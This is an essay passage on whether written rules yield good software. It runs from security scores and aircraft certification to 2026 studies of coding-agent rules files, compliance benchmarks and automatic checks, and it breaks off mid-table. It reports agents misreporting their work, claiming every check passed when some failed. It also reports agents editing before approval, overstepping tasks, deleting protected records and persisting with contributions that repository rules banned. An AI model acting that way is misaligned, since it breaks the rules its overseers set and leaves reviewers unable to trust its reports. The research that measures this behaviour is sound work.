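OpenSSF publishes Scorecard, a tool that rates GitHub repositories from 0 to 10 for security practices such as reviewing changes before merging them. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability more for each extra point, but the score accounted for only 4% of the variation.

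The practices probably weren't causing the vulnerabilities. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and popular software attracts more people who test or attack it. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of the medical records system OpenMRS in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities using five techniques, when the public record listed 11. The number of reported vulnerabilities therefore depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them. The sample also excluded packages with no reported vulnerabilities.

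Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, addressed several of these problems with a sample of 146,951 npm packages. They counted the vulnerabilities open at the time of the study, including those in packages that each project relied on, and adjusted for downloads, age, size, contributors and number of dependencies. Among otherwise similar projects, those with above-median scores had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, which reversed the direction of the earlier association.

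This is the best evidence of the three that good practice and good results go together, but weak evidence that the practices cause the results. Scorecard's overall score includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of the association may be automatic. A project can also lower its vulnerability count by updating the packages it uses, without writing any safer code.

Zahan and Williams examined practices one at a time and found that maintaining the project actively, protecting the main branch against unreviewed changes and declaring a licence were each associated with fewer vulnerabilities. A licence can't stop an attacker, so it is more likely that maintainers who declare one are also careful about other things. Zahan and Williams acknowledge that they could not measure expertise, resources or security culture. Code review was the exception, since it was associated with more vulnerabilities,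 perhaps because reviewers find them.

### How aircraft certification treats process evidence

Aviation demands much more than a list of good practices. According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015), for about two decades, complying with the DO-178B standard was the main way to get regulators' approval for software on commercial aircraft. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011.

Engineers begin with the consequences of a failure. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* lists categories ranging from catastrophic, which could prevent continued safe flight and landing, to no effect. These correspond to five software levels, from Level A, which must meet the most objectives, to Level E, which has none to meet under DO-178B. The standard also sets out activities for achieving the objectives and the records required as evidence, as AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*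 explains. At the more critical levels, someone other than the developer must do some of the verification.

Engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* describes a hypothetical flight-control failure that investigators trace to a detailed requirement that engineers implemented but never tested. Tracing should expose that gap before the aircraft flies. Engineers then measure which parts of the code ran during testing. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

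Under such a regime, the rule against double charges would be a numbered requirement. An auditor could trace it to the code that looks up the payment key, to a test that simulates a lost reply and retries, and to that test's result. For critical software, someone other than the author would have reviewed some of this work. Much of this is evidence about the product, which DO-178C requires along with evidence about the process.

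### What testing can show about rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing alone can't establish the failure rate of software in the most critical systems. A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

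Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, in conditions like those of real use. If failures occur at a constant average rate and the observer began with no opinion about that rate, the probability that it will survive another t hours is:

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To raise that last chance to even 50%, engineers would have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program could test it less, but most of their confidence would then come from that earlier reason.

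A good process might supply such a reason. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, or about 92%. That would be good enough for many purposes, but it leaves one chance in 12 that an aircraft system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the earlier products actually met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance. They find that combining a good process with failure-free testing raises confidence only modestly.

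The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much confidence ordinary tests justify. If a payment page handles 500 realistic lost replies correctly, an observer with no earlier opinion should still allow a 1 in 502 chance that it mishandles the next. A shop with 10,000 lost replies a year could then expect about 20 double charges. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, though, the shop can feasibly run many more tests.

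DO-178B also states that no available method could estimate such low failure rates with enough confidence, so it sets no numerical targets for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini object that this means demanding extreme reliability and then certifying the software by a method that can't establish it. They prefer designs that don't depend on such reliability. Guidance for British nuclear plants, for example, never let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A second program may be a poor backup, though, because independently written programs can fail on the same inputs, as an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed.

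### The rules or the people

Aircraft software has a good safety record, but nobody has established how much of that is due to the standard. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, "or even what that means". Almost every manufacturer follows the same standard, so researchers have no comparable group that doesn't follow it.

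Comparing levels within the standard is a partial substitute. Andy German reported that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. The two levels share most of their requirements, so this is weak evidence against the standard as a whole. It suggests, however, that the extra work at Level A has little effect on the kinds of anomaly that static analysis detects.

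In most of the computer-related aircraft incidents in Peter Ladkin's compendium, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. One example is the Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. In terms of the two formulas given earlier, the standard seems good at ensuring that the program satisfies the specification, but less good at ensuring that the specification meets people's needs.

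In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby credits prescriptive standards with preserving lessons and best practice in fields that change slowly. They work less well for new problems and methods, and they don't state why the prescribed steps should achieve the safety goals. In his project, Holloway aims to reconstruct that missing argument for DO-178C.

On MISRA's own forum, Mackenzie argued that good software comes from the process and the quality of the engineers, and that other coding guidelines, "or perhaps none at all", would work as well as MISRA's. Mackenzie also challenged the standard's maintainers to produce evidence of its value. Another participant had already conceded that the rules help only as part of a good process.

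The dispute remained unsettled long after DO-178B appeared. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chances of success. Users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, could not agree on what following the standard allows someone to claim about a system. Littlewood and Strigini blame this partly on the failure to collect data. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

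Certified airline software is made using both rules and engineers, so passengers have little need to know which deserves the credit. But a team that gives similar rules to a coding agent has replaced many of the engineers, so it needs to know how much of the credit belongs to the rules.

### What carries over to coding agents

The mathematics of testing is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the program, and a popular project will still attract more vulnerability reports than an obscure one. Hatton's inequality also still applies, but with a different value of p. An agent told to clear every warning may make all 280 unnecessary edits in minutes. Whether the agent does more harm than good depends on how often its edits break working code. An agent that follows the rules while writing new code avoids most of this risk, because it leaves few violations to repair.

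The lists of useful rules are unlikely to carry over to AI-generated code, because they differed even between two projects at the same company, and a language model may well make different mistakes from either team.

A good track record is also weaker evidence for an AI agent than for a software company. A company that has completed ten good projects usually starts the eleventh with many of the same engineers, but a supplier can replace an agent's underlying model between one code change and the next.

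Other parts of the old system assumed a trained reader. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing a safe, secure system* compares how MISRA C and another standard, CERT C, treat the same hazard. MISRA C bans the risky construct, while under CERT C the developer should "be aware" of it. Experienced programmers can act on that advice because they know what the hazard looks like, but no tool can check whether they are aware of it. The ban is more useful for code written by an AI agent, because a tool can search the code for the banned construct regardless of what the author understood.

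Certification also relied on people being personally accountable. An engineer who signs a false test record risks their career and perhaps prosecution, so others have some reason to believe the signature. An AI agent faces no such penalty for reporting a test it never ran. The company may still be liable, but that protects customers only if it leads someone there to check the agent's reports. Engineers also remember failures they have lived through and may recognise a similar danger that no rule mentions. Extensive certification records, like tidy code, are weaker evidence of care once agents can draft them.

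Requirements tracing remains more useful than most other certification and coding-standard practices when an AI agent writes the software, because a reviewer can follow a requirement to its test and rerun the test without trusting the agent's account.

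## What real rules files say and what agents' commits show

Rules files for coding agents are new, but researchers can already compare them with the changes agents make, because open-source projects publish both. Their studies are relevant to several steps in the argument that good rules lead to good code, especially whether the rules cover the hazards that matter, whether they are current and whether agents follow them.

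### What projects tell their agents

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 rules files from 1,925 GitHub repositories whose developers already used coding agents. They read a sample of 332 files and recorded which of 16 subjects each one covered. Testing was the most common subject, appearing in 75.9% of files. Implementation details, such as code style, appeared in 70.8%, and system architecture appeared in 68.1%. Only 14.8% of files mentioned security, and 14.5% mentioned performance.

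A file can cover testing without stating any requirement like the payment rule. One file in the survey contains the command for running a project's core tests, their approximate run time of two seconds, and an instruction never to cancel them. It also includes an instruction to write tests that use the page as a person would. This is useful advice, but the agent still has to find out elsewhere what the software should do.

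*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers all 22,854 GitHub repositories that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), recent activity and one of 13 main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder, rising to 59.6% among the 89 with the most stars. Nearly all the projects with such a file gave their agents at least one rule, but only 49.7% had a rule on the most common subject, checking the work before declaring it done. Rules on writing tests were almost as common, at 48.2%, though only about one in 20 of the files with such rules forbade weakening a test to make it pass.

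Language models sorted the statements by subject. Zarzycki sorted 60 of them without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on the broad subject area less than half the time, so the shares for particular subjects are rough. Zarzycki also applied the 16 subjects from the earlier survey and, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many subjects, estimated that 28% of files covered security, compared with 17% in the earlier sample. Popular projects may be more careful, or the practice may have spread since then.

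On either estimate, most rules files contain nothing about security. A reviewer who knows only that a project has a rules file therefore shouldn't assume the agent received any security advice. The project may instead enforce security with scanners or build checks, which the surveys did not count.

The files also give few reasons for their instructions. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of instructions had none, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere. This makes it harder to judge whether a rule is sound or still needed. If the payment rule mentioned the double charge that prompted it, a later maintainer would know that deleting the rule might allow another.

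In about a third of the projects, the rules file also showed signs of copying or AI help. It contained text from a generator, a tool or another project, or first appeared in a commit (a saved set of changes) that carried an AI tool's signature. In 11.5% of the projects, the file still included the exact opening line that Claude Code's setup command writes. However, teams had edited their files after creating them in 81.8% of the projects.

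### Rules that do not match the code

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 of these edits and found that 66 added instructions, while only 19 removed any. Companies may revise their files less often. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them.

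Rules files can go out of date as the code changes. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched rules files for names that were in the code when the file was first committed but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0% of 356 repositories, although such names made up only 1.3% of the references they could check. For example, the rules file for Microsoft's pr-metrics still named a library that the project no longer used. One of the two researchers inspected 50 of these findings and found that only 32 were genuine. The search also missed names that developers had added to the rules files in later edits. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that tools can detect the problem, not as a precise measure of how common it is.

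In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the rules files of 3,346 projects. About 5% pointed to nothing, but many of these were examples or other text that their program had mistaken for real paths. They estimate that 2.2% of all the references were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people. When developers moved or deleted something the rules file mentioned, they usually either corrected the rules file in the same commit or left it alone. By the end of the study, developers had dealt with 61% of these outdated references, and the rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

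Rules about how the parts of a program may depend on each other were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 of them and confirmed that the code already violated 33 (18%) on the day the rule was written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first rules file. One project told its agents, "Do not import encoding/json in business code", when its own code did so in 107 places. The true share is probably higher than 18%, because Ghimire and Damian rechecked 40 of the rules that the checking program had passed and found that it had missed a violation in 5.

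Many rules in real rules files seem to describe the architecture a team wants. Banning a library that the team is phasing out is sensible, since the ban should keep new code from using it. But a reviewer would be wrong to read the ban as a description of the software, because older code still uses the library. The agent reads that code too, so it receives conflicting signals. Suppose a shop's rules file requires every payment request to go through a module that attaches a key, while the older mobile checkout contacts the card company directly. An agent that extends the mobile checkout may copy the existing code instead of following the rule.

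It isn't clear whether agents break such rules more often than people do. Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in 5 of 1,728 commits that showed signs of an agent's help (0.29%) and in 9 of 5,752 others (0.16%). With only 14 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents sometimes act on outdated instructions, as they did in two of the three cases tested in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026).

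### What a reviewer can see in a commit

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with agents' work in the most detail. It matched 621 versions of rules files from public repositories with the 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those versions were in force.

A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and judged each by three criteria. An instruction is explicit if the file states it directly, actionable if it calls for concrete behaviour, and observable if someone could tell from the resulting files whether the agent complied. The table shows how few instructions remained at each stage.

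| Stage | Instructions | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| Turned into a working check | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Checked against at least one commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The 44.0% is an upper limit, because the model classified too many instructions as observable. When a human checked 84 of the files, only 27.7% of their instructions met all three criteria.

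"Run the linter" is explicit and actionable, but not observable. An agent that runs the linter and finds no problems leaves the same files as one that writes tidy code and never runs it. Untidy code would suggest that the agent skipped the linter or ignored its output, but tidy code is very weak evidence either way. Instructions on building and running the software often have this problem. They made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions, but only 2.9% of those that were also observable.

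The rules file in the running example has an instruction of each kind. To see whether the agent followed the ban on second transactions, a reviewer can look for the code that attaches and checks the payment key. But the code doesn't show whether the agent obeyed "Run the payment tests before finishing."

Reviewers can often run the tests or the linter themselves, so it hardly matters whether the agent did. But to check whether the agent followed rules about how to work, such as waiting for approval before editing, they need a record of the session.

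*AgentLens* (2026) describes reviews of complete agent sessions. At least 15 of 32 reviews reported that the agent had skipped or merged steps, started editing before approval or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. At least 10 reported that the agent had failed to verify the work as instructed. In some of these, the agent claimed that every check had passed when some had failed or the necessary tool was missing, and a reviewer who saw only the finished files and the agent's closing message could easily have believed it.

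*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes logging the prompts, commands and command results from every session and linking the log to the commit. The reviewer could then look for the linter's actual output.

### When a rule passes because it never applied

Voria and colleagues had a language model write ten candidate scripts to check compliance with each observable instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits, one obeying the instruction and one breaking it. They kept a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This produced scripts for 62.9% of the observable instructions, but for only 48.5% of those on security.

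One of the researchers reviewed 94 of the scripts and found that 67 (71%) correctly measured what the instruction asked for. The most common mistake was treating an example as the requirement, such as demanding a particular file name that the rules file gave only as an illustration.

The scripts also tended to report success when there was nothing to check, which is called vacuous compliance. For example, a script might enforce a rule that Python function names must be in lower case by searching for names that break it. If a commit changes only a settings file, the script finds no such names and reports that the agent complied. When Voria and colleagues gave the accepted scripts a commit without any relevant files, 62.3% of them reported success.

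Vacuous compliance can make a poor record look excellent. Suppose an agent makes 100 commits, ten of which involve payment code, and follows the payment rule in five of those ten. A checker that counts the other 90 as successes reports 95% compliance, when the true rate is 50%. A reviewer who sees "payment rule: passed" on a change to the shop's help page learns nothing about payments. A better checker would report that the rule did not apply.

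Voria and colleagues therefore ran each script only on commits that changed a relevant type of file. About half of the 4,123 rules had no such commits, which left 2,053. Some vacuous successes probably remain, because the filter is based only on file type. For example, a change to the help page's Python code would still count as a success for a rule about payment code in Python.

### How often agents followed the rules

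Voria and colleagues calculated the share of relevant commits that complied with each of the 2,053 rules. The mean was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all.

Part of this split is due to small samples. The median rule had three relevant commits, and 26.3% of rules had just one, which forced their rate to be 0% or 100%. But among the 819 rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were also at 0% or 100%. If agents had followed every rule at random 60% of the time, at most about 9% of these rules would have been at either extreme (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

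Faulty scripts could also produce such a split, since a script that demands the wrong file name will fail nearly every commit. The scripts checked each changed file in full, so they could count an old violation against an agent that had edited only a different line. These errors understate agents' compliance, while vacuous compliance overstates it, and Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect.

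If the split is mostly real, an average compliance rate is a poor guide to any particular rule. A reviewer who finds that the agent followed three other rules still knows little about the payment rule, which could be among those that agents never follow. Checking whether agents followed the payment rule in earlier commits would be more useful. If they have regularly ignored it, the team has a strong reason to turn it into a build check.

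Compliance also varied by subject:

| Subject of the rule | Rules checked | Mean compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When Voria and colleagues left out rules with few relevant commits, the only difference between subjects that remained significant was between implementation details and testing. Rules on the development process, such as how to format commit messages, had the lowest rate in the table, but there were too few of them to be sure. The 18 security rules can't support any general conclusion.

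Copilot followed its rules more often (66.0% on average) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), and its lead over Claude Code remained when there was more evidence per rule. The agents may not be the reason for these differences, because projects that use different agents also have different rules and programming languages. The rules files came from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues described in 2025, so the results mostly concern older models. They also come only from public repositories.

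All these rules were in files that agents load automatically, so agents are more likely to read them than rules kept elsewhere. In a benchmark in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened other rule files, such as a project's guide for contributors, in only 3.5% of runs.

### Did the rules make a difference?

An agent can comply with a rule simply because it would have written the same code anyway. Voria and colleagues could not rule this out, since they had no record of what the agents would have done without each rule. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues came a little closer to ruling it out by studying two repositories that introduced a rule requiring four-space indentation. The share of the agent's new lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in the repository that used Claude Code, and from 20.2% to 7.6% in the one that used Copilot.

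The rule probably helped, especially in the first repository, where the drop was so large. But with no comparison group, a new model or an automatic formatting tool could have contributed in either case. Indentation is also about the easiest thing to ask of an agent, so success there doesn't show that a rule can make an agent handle lost replies and simultaneous retries correctly.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared code quality in open-source projects before and after the projects adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) rose by 53% in those without shared AI configuration, such as a rules file, and by 27% in those with it. Static-analysis warnings also rose 1.7 times as much in projects without shared configuration. Commits grew by about a third in both groups, so the smaller rise in complexity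 was not due to projects with configuration changing their code less often.

These results may mean that rules files limit the damage agents do, but as with the npm packages, they could also arise because more careful teams write such files, or because those teams use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge this and present the association as a hypothesis for others to test. They recorded only whether the files existed, not whether agents followed them.

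Complexity and warnings are also indirect measures of quality, and the NXP studies showed that rule violations can be poor predictors of faults. None of these studies of rules files counted the bugs that following a rule prevented or breaking one let through. A team could start collecting that evidence by recording, for every failure such as a double charge, whether the agent had broken a relevant rule and how often it had broken the same rule without harm.

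## Benchmarks of whether agents follow written rules

In real commits, the rules, tasks and models differ from project to project, so it is hard to tell why one agent complied and another did not. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and rules. It can also test separately whether an agent reads the rules and whether it then follows them, which are two steps in the argument that good rules lead to good code.

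### Finding the rules and following them

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark built from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects, including Django and matplotlib. A language model extracted 1,759 rules, and the researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and could be checked by a program. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. The model then wrote a checking program for each rule. Each program first checks whether the rule applies to what the agent did. This avoids counting a rule as followed when it didn't apply, a problem that inflated some scores for real commits.

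The 500 tasks are real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection. Agents had to fix each bug and prepare a complete contribution, with commits and a description for reviewers. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) attempted every task in two agent frameworks. None was among the strongest models available by the end of 2026. Each agent attempted each task once with the web address of the project's documentation and an instruction to consult it, and once with a local file containing all the project's rules, for 8,000 runs in total.

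Agents that had to find the rules themselves fixed over 80% of the bugs but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Giving them the rules raised compliance from about 57% to 66% and barely changed the share of bugs they fixed. The 57% rate is close to the average of 59.8% that Voria and colleagues found in real commits, although the two studies used different rules and counted compliance differently.

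In 71.1% of the runs in the first setting, the agent never tried to fetch the documentation. More than half of the attempts failed, in some cases because the framework cut off long output, so the agent retrieved any of the rules in only 12.6% of runs. The first setting therefore mostly measures how well agents guess a project's rules. In the second setting, agents opened the local file in 91.6% of runs but still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Loading a rules file automatically therefore solves the retrieval problem but doesn't ensure that agents follow the rules.

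The table shows compliance by subject in OpenHands, the framework with the higher scores.

| Subject of the rule | Rules | Agent had to find the rules | Agent received the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
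| Code quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull requests and releases | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents followed about 84% of style rules whether or not they were given the rules, because models already write code in the usual style. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing from tidy code about whether the agent read the rules file. Compliance with commit rules rose the most when agents were given the rules. Commit rules vary arbitrarily between projects (Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask forbids one), so an agent can't guess them but can easily follow them once it knows them.

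Agents did worst on rules about the use of AI, such as disclosing which tools the contributor used. This is partly due to the benchmark's design. Eighteen of the 823 rules, most of them in this category, require a person to do something, such as certify that they have read and understood the change, so an agent working alone can't satisfy them.

Among runs that fixed the bug, 50.3% of the violations left no trace in the final patch. For instance, an agent might commit its work without first running the test suite. Dang and colleagues could detect these violations because they had a full record of each run.

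### How good the checkers are

Two software engineers independently reviewed 150 of the checking programs. They accepted an average of 87.2%, adjusted for the size of each project. They disagreed most often about programs that might apply a rule to work it didn't cover, so some of the recorded violations are probably false.

Most of the programs (64%) only approximate their rule. For example, one Django rule is that the subject line of a commit should be in the past tense, and the program checks whether the line starts with a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. This method agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. When Dang and colleagues used only the 294 exact programs, compliance rates changed by at most 4.7 percentage points and giving agents the rules helped slightly more, so the approximations do not explain the main results.

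The gaps in coverage are more serious. Across all 8,000 runs, 304 of the rules never applied, often because they concern work that bug fixes rarely involve, such as retiring an old function. Even when a rule on code quality did apply, the program could determine whether it was followed only 27% of the time, since checking many of these rules requires a full test run or another tool. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about some of the rules that matter most for correctness.

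An agent can also get a higher compliance rate by doing less. In one comparison, six rules applied to a one-line commit with no description, and it passed all of them. For a fuller contribution with a description and release notes, 24 rules applied and it passed 23. The fuller contribution scores lower, at 96% rather than 100%, although most reviewers would prefer it.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

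RepoComplianceBench, the benchmark in which agents rarely opened separate policy files, covers 106 issues from 49 repositories. It tests four kinds of rules on the use of AI: requirements to disclose it, requirements to run certain checks, steps reserved for a human, and bans on all AI contributions. The researchers ran four coding agents on older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the range of compliance across the four agents.

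| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in a file that loads automatically | After one message naming the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Decline to contribute where AI is banned | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose their involvement, but hardly affected whether they ran the required checks. Telling an agent exactly which rule it had broken worked much better. This is probably close to the best any automatic reminder could do, because the researchers sent the message only after confirming the violation.

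When a repository's rules banned agents from contributing a fix that the user had asked for, the agents nearly always did what the user asked. They also persisted after a message that named the ban and asked them to withdraw, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. This weakens the defense that the agents worked in a sandbox and a person could still have decided not to submit the result. The results for rules that leave a step to a human are much less certain, since each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

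A shop might well want a rule of this kind, such as "Do not change the payment code without approval." This evidence suggests that denying the agent permission to edit those files would work better than a written rule.

### The form of the file and the length of the session

Much of the advice on rules files concerns their form, such as Anthropic's recommendation to keep them under 200 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested four features of these files in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with the older model Sonnet 4.6. Each file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, no model wrote this comment, so its presence shows that the agent was following the rule.

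Compliance was between 60% and 68% for files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, with no steady trend. It did not change detectably when the instruction was moved from the top of the file to the middle or the bottom, when the guidance was split across several files, or when a second file contradicted the instruction. The evidence of no effect is strongest for length and contradiction. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed differences of up to about six percentage points.

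The task affected compliance more than any of these features did. Agents complied in 71.3% of functions when they built a new dashboard, but in 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Only one of the five tasks mainly involved changing existing code, so it isn't clear whether agents generally comply less often in such work.

Compliance also fell as sessions went on. The odds of compliance, meaning the chance that the agent complies divided by the chance that it does not, fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function:

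odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

At this rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later. But the decline varied by task, from steep for the dashboard to undetectable for a task that added a login system. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs replication.

*ContextEcho* (2026) reports a related result from long coding sessions. On some models, greater drift from the assistant's normal manner coincided with weaker compliance with the agreed format for exchanging data between programs. Neither study shows how session length affects a rule like the payment rule, which is much harder to follow than a rule requiring a fixed comment. Still, a reviewer who finds a rule followed in the first few functions should also check the last few.

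### Whether the broken rules matter

Many of the rules in these benchmarks seem trivial. For example, whether a commit message is in the past tense doesn't matter to the software's users. If agents break such rules but follow the important ones, the 43.1% figure overstates the danger.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, provide some support for this objection. They tested three smaller models on 121 tasks from six Python projects, using 160 rules drawn from the projects' documentation and code. Some rules concern how the software behaves, including its compatibility with existing programs. Others concern what should accompany a change, such as tests, documentation and a changelog entry. Without extra guidance, agents followed 88–96% of the rules about behavior but only 25–34% of the rules about what should accompany a change.

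The researchers also built a tool that automatically collects a project's rules and gives them to the agent. It raised compliance with the second group to 33–49% but left compliance with the first roughly unchanged. Even with the tool, agents both passed all the functional tests and followed every applicable rule in fewer than 10% of tasks.

So agents break the weightier rules less often, but still too often for payments. If they broke the payment rule as often as these rules on behaviour, they would violate it in about 4% to 12% of the changes to which it applied. The rules in the second group are not all trivial, since they include writing tests.

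Functional tests can miss important violations too. In one task, an agent modified Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. The existing code repairs certain malformed characters before passing text to the encoder. The agent added a second route to the encoder without this repair. Its patch passed all 18 functional checks, but text with those characters would fail on the new route.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses constraints from code review, which are more likely to matter because a reviewer thought them worth raising. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke these constraints. Whether agents follow a rule may depend less on its importance than on where they encounter it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on workplace tasks that were not limited to coding. The models broke serious rules, such as a ban on deleting records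 needed for a lawsuit, in 32.2% of runs when the rule was in an internal document and 4.7% when the user stated it.

### Turning rules into automatic checks

A team that can't rely on an agent to follow written rules can enforce some of them with software outside the model. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that automatically converts a rules file into checks.

The system first reads each instruction together with the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A language model rewrites the instruction as a complete statement and sorts it by type. A coding agent then writes a suitable check:

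- For rules about commands, a small program intercepts each command before it runs. The rules file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids "npm run compile", so the program blocks that command and prints the rule.
- For rules about code, the check searches the structure of each source file for forbidden patterns.
- For rules about architecture, it maps which parts of the program import which others and looks for forbidden connections.
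- If a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the change, but it can only issue a warning.

The agent sees each violation and has up to five rounds to correct its work. Hooks in a coding agent allow similar corrections. When a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again (*YUL*, 2026).

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, an older model. With the checks, 88.3% of the final patches had no detected violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent had the same rules only in its prompt. The checks eliminated violations of the rules on commands and architecture without reducing the share of bugs the agent fixed. These are percentages of whole patches, so they are not comparable with SWE-CC's percentages of rules.

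The comparison favours the checks because the same programs gave the agent feedback and scored its final patch. It shows that an agent can satisfy a check given several attempts, but not that the result is what the rule's author wanted. People examined 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and found that 82.8% were genuine. A language model wrote the rules files from each project's documentation and settings, and its rules may be easier to turn into checks than rules written by people.

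Sharma also had a second model criticise each patch, and reports that only 50.3% of those patches were free of violations. This figure, which would mean that the critic made compliance worse, is doubtful because the paper gives the same result, 151 of 300 patches, for the critic's own verdict on them. Sharma may have used the critic's verdict in both places.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from checks in a smaller test. They took corrections that people had given to coding agents, such as a reminder to clean up temporary files, and wrote 19 new tasks in which 29 of these preferences applied. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences when given no rules, 55.0% with the rules in the prompt and 70.1% when the rules came with explicit checks. The models followed 54.0% when given only the relevant rules, without checks, so having too many rules was probably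 not the main problem.

Restricting what an agent can do also helps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured how often agents overstepped their task, for example by changing more than the user had asked. Permission rules combined with purpose-built tools reduced overstepping by up to 52% without harming task performance. Voria and colleagues recommend concentrating automatic checks on the rules and agents with the worst records, and checking again whenever a team changes agents.

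### Which rules a program can check

The table shows how a program might check several rules. The first five come from the projects that Dang et al. and Sharma describe, and the last is the payment rule.

| Rule | Possible check | What it could miss or misjudge |
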